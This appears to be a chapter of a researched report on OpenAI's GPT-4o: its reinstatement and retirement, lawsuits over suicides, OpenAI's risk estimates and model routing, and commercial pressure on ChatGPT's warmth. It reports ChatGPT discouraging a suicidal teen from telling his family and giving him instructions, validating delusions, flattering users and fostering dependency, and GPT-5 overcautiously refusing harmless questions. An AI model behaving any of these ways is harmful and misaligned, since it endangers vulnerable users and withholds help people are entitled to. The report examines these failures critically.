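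GPT-4o may, however, have helped create the demand for its own return. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and this pattern was more common with the friendly versions. Such people might campaign for a model just as hard as people it had helped, so we can't tell from the campaign alone which group its supporters belong to.

One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) was worried about being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, saying "I am not blind", but also mourned GPT-4o and called GPT-5 horrible. It is hard to say which feeling reflects the person's considered choice. Perhaps both do, and the person would have liked GPT-4o's warmth with less of a pull to keep coming back.

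The argument from choice also leaves out everyone except the user. If a chatbot convinces a man that he owes his brother no apology, the brother is harmed too, though he never chose to use the chatbot. Even if users are fully informed when they choose a model, it could still do more harm than good.

How much we can learn from a person's choice therefore depends on what they used GPT-4o for. The writer who compared two critiques of the same story had a fair chance of judging which was better. Someone who asked whether they had treated a friend badly had a much lower chance, because the answer that felt best could also mislead them.

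## What did OpenAI know about GPT-4o's risks while it stayed on sale, and why did it retire the model?

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it knew that the model could miss signs of delusion and emotional dependency. By the end of October it had test results showing that GPT-4o handled conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance worse than an updated GPT-5. It kept selling GPT-4o for another three and a half months, though it passed sensitive messages to other models. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because hardly anyone still chose it, but worry about harm probably contributed. By then OpenAI had little to lose commercially by retiring the model, so the retirement is weak evidence about how much commercial pressure there had been to keep it.

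### What OpenAI knew, and when

| Date | What OpenAI heard or said | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | People write to Altman that ChatGPT is revealing mysteries of the universe to them | Users' reports |
| 4 August 2025 | GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency | Admission |
| 26 August 2025 | ChatGPT is to blame for the death of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine | Allegation in a lawsuit |
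| August 2025 | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Admission |
| October 2025 | GPT-4o was harming some users | Admission by Altman |
| 27 October 2025 | Clinicians find more undesired replies from GPT-4o than from the updated GPT-5 | OpenAI's own test |
| 6 November 2025 | ChatGPT is to blame for four suicides and three other mental health crises | Allegations in seven lawsuits |
| 3 February 2026 | Twelve lawsuits are similar enough for one judge to manage together | Court ruling on procedure |

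Altman asked a few of his lieutenants to look into the March emails. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the behavior "on our radar". But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. That is partly why the company didn't know in the spring how common the problem was. By June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was telling colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users.

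OpenAI had faced a similar problem in 2020 with Replika, which used OpenAI's technology in an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with these friends. Some OpenAI employees thought that letting Replika use the technology was too risky, while others said, much as Altman would in August 2025, that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger was talking about the general danger of training chatbots to keep people coming back, so the remark doesn't show that anyone predicted what GPT-4o would do.

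By November 2025 the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a victims' support group, has collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. These cases made the danger hard to dismiss, but they can't show how much worse GPT-4o was than other models. It was the default in the most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably appear in most of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

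### What the lawsuits allege, and what the courts have decided

Two weeks after GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Adam signed up for ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. In its last messages before he died in April, it gave him practical instructions.

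On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal defense on 25 November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. PolitiFact adds that OpenAI accused him of breaking its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

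The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot could recommend help a hundred times and still do serious harm in other messages. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to establish what caused his death, but they also make him the kind of user safeguards are supposed to protect. The argument about the terms may matter in court, but it does little to show that the product was safe for a suicidal teenager.

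Seven more lawsuits, each over a different tragedy, followed on 6 November. The Star's *'Artificial evil'* (2025) notes that the first paragraph of every complaint ended by calling the tragedy the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". The same two organizations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, represented the plaintiffs, so the shared wording and the common theory about ChatGPT's design came from one legal team.

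The lawyers set out that theory in a petition to have the cases handled together, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. They cited its memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, insistence on continuing the conversation and constant availability. They also said the cases involved the same version of the product, which Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* identifies as GPT-4o. If the courts accepted this theory, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI built the model to hold people's attention.

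So far the courts haven't ruled on it. On 30 January 2026, a judge heard a petition to coordinate the state cases against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that he had coordinated 13 cases, and other outlets repeated that number. The written order, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists only 12. The judge left out a thirteenth because the court had no information that the parties had received proper notice. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The judge found the cases complex and suitable for joint management, and paused them until a permanent judge took over. He made no finding about whether GPT-4o was defective or had hurt anyone.

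The litigation has grown since then. In July, lawyers told the new judge, Ethan Schulman, that the number of lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Private plaintiffs filed four more suits on 14 October, the day eight states sued OpenAI separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the lawyers expected the private suits to join the coordinated cases.

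The local news site Focal News reported 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI by 1 December 2026, in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them concern GPT-4o. The family in the headline lost their son in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect it from strict product liability. Under strict liability, the families would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. Negligence does require proof of carelessness, so what OpenAI knew, and when, would matter more.

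A related case is going ahead outside the coordinated group. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried and failed to stop the suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Letting the case continue doesn't mean its allegations are true.

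Adam Raine died four months before GPT-4o's reinstatement, so his death is not evidence that bringing the model back did harm. But from late August, OpenAI was selling GPT-4o while facing a detailed, public allegation that ChatGPT had contributed to the child's death.

### How common were the danger signs?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. It also estimated that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.15% had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, though some people belong to more than one group.

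OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed definitions of worrying signs, having outside clinicians review them, and looking for those signs in a sample of real conversations. Signs of attachment included an exclusive bond with the model at the expense of the person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The 0.15% figure is consistent with Altman's remark in August that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT.

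OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the numbers a lot because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them will flag 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 300 people. The estimated rate is then 0.07% instead of the true 0.05%, and more than 40% of the people flagged are false alarms. A detector that misses more people could instead produce an estimate that is too low. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

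The estimates also cover only one week. Over 20 weeks, the share could range from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to 1.4%, if they were different people each week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. But most of those people presumably never have a crisis with a chatbot.

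The estimates combine all of ChatGPT's models, which is the biggest problem with using them to judge GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers made them after GPT-5 had become the default, so most of the conversations they sampled were probably with GPT-5. The most attached users may well have gone back to GPT-4o, which would have made its rate higher than the average, but OpenAI gave no separate figure. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some users with psychosis.

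### Was GPT-5 safer?

The same day, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 that it had released on 3 October. Psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 of the two models' replies to difficult messages. The post also reports automated tests comparing the 3 October version with the mid-August version of GPT-5.

| Kind of conversation | Replies clinicians reviewed | Reduction in undesired replies, GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | August GPT-5's score on automated test | October GPT-5's score |
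|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' results imply that GPT-4o gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as many undesired replies as the October GPT-5. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so the absolute difference is unknown. If GPT-4o had failed in 50 of 100 conversations about emotional reliance, GPT-5 would have failed in 29, and if GPT-4o had failed in 10, GPT-5 would have failed in about 6. OpenAI chose hard cases, so both models would fail less often in ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, a gap of this size in all three areas is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o did worse, particularly since OpenAI was reporting it about a model it still sold.

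However, GPT-5's August version did poorly on two of the automated tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that those two tests didn't exist when that version came out. The scores are low partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. OpenAI gave no scores for GPT-4o. So the clinicians' comparison shows that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o by October, but OpenAI hasn't shown that GPT-5 was safer in August, when the company decided to bring GPT-4o back. The August version tested dates from the 15th, so it was presumably the one that OpenAI had just made warmer in response to the protests.

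Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe two outside comparisons that also favored GPT-5. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test GPT-5 against GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition rather than only recommending a crisis line. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its study of heavy use found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises significantly better, though it still struggled when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

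Those weaknesses are close to the main worries about GPT-4o, which are long conversations and people who can't stop having them. Moving everyone to GPT-5 would probably have reduced the risk of a disastrous reply to someone in crisis, but it would have done less to help a man who talks to ChatGPT for five hours every night.

### Switching sensitive messages to another model

OpenAI's main safeguard for GPT-4o after its return was to stop it from answering some messages. On 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, whichever model the user had chosen. The blogger Reece (2025) approved but thought it "a shame this wasn't in place earlier".

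By 28 September OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, Turley said that ChatGPT might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The switch applied to one message at a time. If a woman asked GPT-4o for a soup recipe and then mentioned that she had been crying since her divorce, GPT-5 might answer that message, and GPT-4o might answer her next question about the soup.

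In early September, OpenAI gave signs of acute distress as its example of what would trigger the system, but Turley's statement extended the switching to "sensitive and emotional topics", as The Decoder pointed out. That description would cover most of the conversations that made people fond of GPT-4o.

Many subscribers were furious about the switching. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they couldn't turn it off and often couldn't tell when it had happened. One subscriber called the menu of models "basically UI theater". At first users had to ask ChatGPT which model was answering. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, says the company later described a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under a reply. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on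 ChatGPT* reports that other users and many experts welcomed the change, while critics said it treated adults like children.

The objection is stronger for ordinary sadness than for a crisis. An adult can reasonably choose GPT-4o's company after a bad day at work, and has paid for it. But someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts is in a poor position to choose a model, and the clinicians' results suggest that GPT-5 would be more likely to respond well. In both cases, the lack of an obvious notice was harder to defend.

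OpenAI also added safeguards to ChatGPT as a whole. It began searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm, let parents receive alerts if their children seemed to be planning to hurt themselves, and by January had introduced in most markets a system that estimates whether a user is under 18.

The switching is evidence that OpenAI was willing to upset attached customers, because it took GPT-4o away from them in the conversations where many of them most wanted it. It also made GPT-4o easier to keep selling, since OpenAI could say that a safer model was handling the dangerous moments. It is unclear how well the switching worked. GPT-4o was back on sale for more than six weeks before the tests began, and OpenAI didn't report in its October post how many sensitive messages the system missed.

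### From assurance to retirement

In mid-October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could therefore be more of a friend again. At a livestreamed question session later that month, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said some users loved the model and that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", according to The Decoder. He still promised to keep it available to paying adults.

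Three months later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now had the warmth and creative support GPT-4o's users had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring models let it concentrate on those most people use. It didn't mention the lawsuits or harm to users as a reason.

Some evidence supports the official explanation. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day, including the original GPT-5, which was only six months old, and it removed GPT-5.1 in March. GPT-4o had lasted unusually long by comparison, and OpenAI would have needed a special reason to keep it.

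The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by The Decoder, reported another reason for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harmful outcomes was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The officials are unnamed, but their comments fit the clinicians' results and OpenAI's efforts to keep GPT-4o out of sensitive conversations. If they still found the model hard to contain in early 2026, they evidently didn't think switching models in those conversations had solved the problem.

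Both explanations may be true. OpenAI also had a legal reason to emphasize low usage, because saying publicly that it was withdrawing GPT-4o as unsafe would have helped the plaintiffs. It announced the retirement the day before the court hearing on coordinating their cases. The timing may be a coincidence, since the petition to coordinate them had been pending since November and OpenAI was retiring old models anyway.

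More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". Some users were upset that they would lose their AI partners the day before Valentine's Day. One, a former family therapist, feared that the removal could lead to suicides. OpenAI staff had discussed how to break the news respectfully, and a help page acknowledged that the change could be hard for people who had relied on the model in stressful times. Altman had told paying adults in October that they could keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice of its retirement.

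OpenAI plans to keep offering GPT-4o to software developers through its API until January 2027. This weakens the safety explanation somewhat, because companion apps can still use the model, presumably without ChatGPT's switching or break reminders. But many developers use it for tasks like sorting emails, where its warmth matters little, and a sudden shutdown would break their software.

### How many people is 0.1%?

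OpenAI didn't say whether its 0.1% figure was a share of weekly or daily ChatGPT users. The table shows how many people would be using GPT-4o in each case, and the most revenue OpenAI could lose if all of them paid $20 a month and canceled.

| Assumed base | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Payments at risk per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million daily users | 100,000 | $2 million | $24 million |
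| 300 million daily users | 300,000 | $6 million | $72 million |
| 800 million weekly users | 800,000 | $16 million | $192 million |

The lowest row is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that hundreds of millions of people a day were using ChatGPT as early as April 2025. Several hundred thousand daily users is a reasonable guess. More people than that would have used GPT-4o at least occasionally. If a typical fan chose it on two days a week, it would have 3.5 times as many weekly users as daily users.

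The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it, because free users had lost access in August. If, for illustration, 5% of users paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those eligible. If the share who paid was closer to 3%, as it was in August 2025, the figure would be about 3.5%. Both estimates may be too high, because subscribers probably use ChatGPT on more days than free users do and so may make up a larger share of daily users.

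OpenAI was right that the great majority of users had moved on, since even 2% is a small minority. But GPT-4o wasn't the default, and many people never change the default. Some who had liked it may also have given up on it because OpenAI kept switching their emotional conversations to GPT-5. The low figure in January is therefore partly a result of OpenAI's own decisions, and it can't show how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been free and none of their messages had been switched to another model.

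### Does the retirement count against commercial pressure?

The retirement of GPT-4o is some evidence that OpenAI wouldn't keep a validating model on sale for as long as anyone paid for it. In retiring the model, the company gave up a product that people were paying for, angered some of its most loyal customers and went back on Altman's assurance.

But a company that cared only about money might well have retired GPT-4o too. On the figures above, OpenAI stood to lose at most between 0.1% and 1% of its $20 billion annualized revenue. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because many GPT-4o users would keep their subscriptions and move to one of OpenAI's newer, warmer models. Keeping GPT-4o meant reserving computing capacity for it, maintaining special safeguards, and taking on more legal risk, since any new tragedy involving it would have come after OpenAI had admitted that the model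 was harming some users. Because a cautious company and a greedy one would both have had good reasons to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, the retirement is only weak evidence of which kind OpenAI was.

The 109 days between the October comparison and the retirement are more informative. By 27 October, OpenAI had a model that it considered substantially safer, and Vasan's team and the MIT lab had also found it better. If safety had been its overriding concern, OpenAI could have announced then that it would retire GPT-4o in January, giving attached users about three months to adjust. Instead, it kept GPT-4o available with extra safeguards and no end date.

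OpenAI may have had reasons other than money for keeping GPT-4o on sale. After the August backlash it had promised not to remove the model abruptly, it believed in letting adults choose, and it may have expected the switching to prevent the worst outcomes. Some users would also have suffered from losing GPT-4o. Still, OpenAI accepted a known risk to some users to keep offering a model that others wanted, and it offered that model only to paying users.

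## How did competition and revenue affect ChatGPT's warmth after the reinstatement?

OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer in the months after it restored GPT-4o, and competition was probably one reason. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that users weren't connecting with the newer, safer model. Weeks later OpenAI released a friendlier model, which did slightly worse than its predecessor on the company's mental health tests. It is harder to say whether ChatGPT also became more sycophantic, because those tests measured other risks. OpenAI didn't always yield to commercial pressure, since it shelved a plan for erotic conversations that might well have attracted users.

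### The October "Code Orange"

In mid-August, OpenAI made GPT-5 a little warmer after complaints that it was too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. On 3 October it released a safer version, which later outperformed GPT-4o in the clinicians' comparison. OpenAI had worked on this version with more than 170 mental health experts, and estimated that it cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

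Turley declared the "Code Orange" that same month. He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He also said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, including 5% growth in daily active users by the end of the year.

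This is the clearest evidence that someone senior at OpenAI saw a safer model's manner as a commercial problem. But the word "safer" comes from the reporters' paraphrase, so Turley may not have blamed the safety work. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* mentions that users found GPT-5 not only colder but also overly cautious and less helpful with simple tasks. If ChatGPT refuses a harmless question about cough syrup, fixing that could bring users back without making it flatter them.

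The 5% goal was also fairly modest. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October and more than 900 million by late February, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Growth at that pace would add roughly 6% by the end of December, even if nobody visited more often. But Turley couldn't have known in October how fast the audience would grow, and OpenAI was behind on its bigger goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which it missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

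In a mid-October post on X, Altman promised to relax restrictions that OpenAI had added out of concern for users' mental health. He said a new version of ChatGPT would let people choose a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. He wrote that it would act like a friend only for users who wanted that, and not because OpenAI was trying to maximize usage.

A goal of 5% more daily users is far from maximizing usage, so Altman's denial may have been sincere. But the goal gave OpenAI a business reason to offer the friend-like ChatGPT people were asking for, in addition to the principle of treating adults like adults. Both were reasons to build the same product, so we can't tell from the product alone which one mattered more.

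### How the models changed

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the most-used version, GPT-5.1 Instant, as "now warmer" and says users had told the company that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to". As background to the update, Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) says users had openly rebelled whenever ChatGPT's personality changed.

OpenAI also added "Friendly", "Efficient", "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky" styles to ChatGPT, which already had presets such as "Cynic", "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd". Simo argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a single default can't suit everyone, just as human assistants can't all behave the same way. By January 2026, users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm separately. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

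Presets are a sensible response to the August protests because they let users choose how enthusiastic ChatGPT is, whether they miss GPT-4o's enthusiasm or find it tiresome. But OpenAI also made the default warmer, which affected everyone who never opens the settings. Some of those people may be vulnerable, and they didn't deliberately choose a friendlier chatbot.

GPT-5.1's safety results were mixed. OpenAI tested the models on difficult conversations, typically very long ones in which an earlier model had already behaved badly. OpenAI reported a "slight regression" on mental health in GPT-5.1 Instant from the 3 October version of GPT-5, though it still did better than the 15 August version. It also did somewhat worse on emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the slower reasoning model, did better on mental health than the model it replaced.

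Within six weeks, OpenAI lost a little of the safety it had gained in October, in the same release that made its most-used model warmer. The warmth may have caused the decline, but OpenAI also changed other things, including how well the model followed instructions, and a small difference in test scores can be due to chance. The "Code Orange" probably didn't prompt OpenAI to start work on GPT-5.1, because the model came out only a few weeks after Turley's message. OpenAI had probably begun the work earlier, when users were already complaining about GPT-5's tone.

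Neither test measures sycophancy. A model could avoid encouraging delusions and unhealthy attachment but still overpraise a user's writing. OpenAI published sycophancy figures when it launched GPT-5, before any of the warmer updates. If GPT-5.1 scored as low on the same test, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had added warmth without flattery. This should be possible, since agreement swayed people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment and a warm tone did not.

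In January 2026, OpenAI promised further work on ChatGPT's personality and fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". In March it cut back the teasers GPT-5.3 Instant had been using to invite people to read on. People may come back more often to a chatbot that doesn't preach, but fewer teasers probably mean shorter conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has a section on mental health tests with simulated users. Such tests can show better than a fixed script how a model responds as a conversation develops, which matters because GPT-4o's worst reported failures came in long conversations. But none of the headings in the card's safety chapter refers to sycophancy. The mental health tests could show that a newer model handles a crisis better, but not whether it tells an ordinary user the truth about a business plan.

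### The December "code red"

Altman's "code red" of 1 December was the next step up on an internal scale of yellow, orange and red. Search Engine Land reports that he asked for urgent improvements to ChatGPT's personalization, speed, reliability and range, with daily calls and temporary transfers between teams. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and an assistant called Pulse. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

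The main threat was Google. Its Gemini chatbot grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and in November Google released a new model that beat OpenAI's on important benchmarks. ChatGPT was still much bigger, but growth that fast would worry any market leader, particularly one whose customers can switch by opening another app.

The part of Altman's memo most relevant to warmth is his request for "better use of user signals." Schechner and colleagues interpret it as a call to rely more on users' one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the increase in engagement. They see the memo as part of a longer disagreement at OpenAI between people who want a popular product and people who want to pursue research toward human-level AI and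 beyond.

"Better use" could also mean more careful use. After the April rollback, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily, and engineers might have improved the signals by giving less weight to clicks that reward flattery. Altman's other requests, such as faster answers, had little to do with a model's manner.

OpenAI's executives described the code red as routine. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" and said many businesses do the same from time to time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). He found it "quite refreshing" at a company with so many projects. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared code reds before when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one topic (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive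 Says*).

They may well be right, and the name alone shouldn't count for much. But the goal matters more than the procedure, and a routine procedure can serve a commercial goal. In December, OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT better and more popular while a rival was gaining on it.

The memo is strong evidence that OpenAI was under pressure, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed. It doesn't establish that engineers gave users' clicks more weight in a later model, let alone that such a model flattered people more. The evidence of a change in behavior is much better for GPT-5.1, because OpenAI itself described that model as warmer and published test results.

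### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In his October post, Altman also said that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. That would have reversed a 2021 rule that banned developers from using OpenAI's technology for "adult content". OpenAI made the rule after its experience with Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Replika users became distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled people writing online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings.

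OpenAI therefore had some idea of the risks of selling sexual and emotional companionship when it announced the adult mode. It said it would ask its new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users, but Altman had already announced the feature.

OpenAI twice delayed the launch of a version of ChatGPT for adults. In January 2026 it said it was still making progress, and in March it shelved the erotic mode indefinitely. Staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

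The reversal is evidence against the idea that OpenAI would add any feature that kept people coming back. Altman had publicly committed to an erotic chatbot, and it would probably have brought its users back more often. The staff objections also suggest that employees could still stop a popular feature, which the Model Behavior team had failed to do in April 2025.

But investors objected as well, so the decision wasn't necessarily a sacrifice of profit for safety. A sex scandal involving a teenager who got past the age checks could have cost OpenAI far more than adult mode earned. OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere and may have seen adult mode as another distraction. It shut down Sora the same week, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed.

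### What a loyal subscriber is worth

A flat fee supports OpenAI's argument about time spent, since extra minutes use computing power and bring in no revenue. But OpenAI still has an incentive to keep people paying $20 a month.

If a constant share c of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscription lasts 1/c months. At 5%, that is 20 months, which brings in $400 at $20 a month. If cancellations fall to 4%, the average rises to 25 months and $500. OpenAI then earns 25% more per subscriber without raising the price or attracting anyone new.

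Longer subscriptions add less profit if loyal subscribers also talk more, because computing costs rise. Suppose the average subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $8 a month to serve. OpenAI keeps $240 if the subscriber stays for 20 months and $300 if a warmer model extends that to 25. But if the warmer model also raised the monthly cost by 30%, to $10.40, it would cancel out the $60 gain.

Under these invented costs, the most profitable subscriber would miss ChatGPT terribly if it were gone but use it little. GPT-4o's most devoted fans probably didn't fit that description, since many of them talked to it for hours. A company that thought carefully about profit would want subscribers to feel attached without having long conversations, so its promise not to optimize for time spent would cost it little.

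For a company of OpenAI's size, lowering the monthly cancellation rate by even one percentage point is worth a great deal of effort. Suppose 2.5 million people subscribe each month. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the total levels off at 50 million, where as many people leave as join. If 4% cancel, it levels off at 62.5 million. At $20 a month, the additional 12.5 million subscribers would pay $3 billion a year. This somewhat overstates the gain, because some subscribers are on the cheaper Go plan and the total would take years to build up.

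Bloomberg Law, citing The Wall Street Journal, described OpenAI's subscriber cancellation rate in April 2026 as a continuing challenge. OpenAI hasn't published the rate or said whether people who use ChatGPT as a companion cancel less often than people who use it for work. Without those numbers, the claim that warmth protects subscription revenue is plausible but unproven.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February 2026, and at the end of that month it said January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. Losing GPT-4o evidently didn't put off many newcomers, who as free users hadn't been able to choose the model since August anyway. The figure doesn't show how many of the model's fans left, because it only covers people who joined.

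### How advertising changes the incentive

OpenAI began showing ads to Free and Go users in the United States in February 2026. Until then, an extra hour of chatting by a free user only cost the company money, unless it eventually persuaded that person to subscribe. With ads, that hour can also bring in revenue.

The clearest change was that frequent visits became more valuable to OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026) reported in March that about 85% of users were eligible to see ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. Users can see ads only on days when they open ChatGPT, so if daily users rose by 5% and each saw as many ads as before, ad revenue would rise by about 5%.

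Advertising gives OpenAI more reason to build a chatbot that people consult before buying something than one they confide in. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most ad campaigns now pay for clicks or aim for outcomes such as sales. A two-minute conversation comparing running shoes could therefore earn OpenAI more than a two-hour one about a divorce. OpenAI also said in January that it wouldn't place ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health.

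Confiding in ChatGPT and shopping with it may reinforce each other. A woman who talks to ChatGPT about her divorce may also ask it about sofas for her new apartment. In some countries and with some settings, OpenAI's ad system can use context from a person's wider use of ChatGPT, so a user who shares more may see better-targeted ads. Warmth could therefore help the ad business even if no ads appear in emotional conversations.

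The trade publication PPC Land argues that every platform with ads eventually faces pressure to show more of them and to maximize the time users spend on it, and doubts whether OpenAI will keep its pledge while pursuing its revenue targets. OpenAI replies that it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It adds that ads help pay for a free service used by more than a billion people a week, and that its measures of trust and overall experience have stayed strong as ads spread.

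That reply is a good answer to the fear that ChatGPT will recommend a mattress because its maker paid, but only a partial answer to PPC Land's concern. ChatGPT could ignore advertisers in every answer and still have a manner that OpenAI chose because it brings people back to see more ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, but those who depend on long conversations are the least likely to do so.

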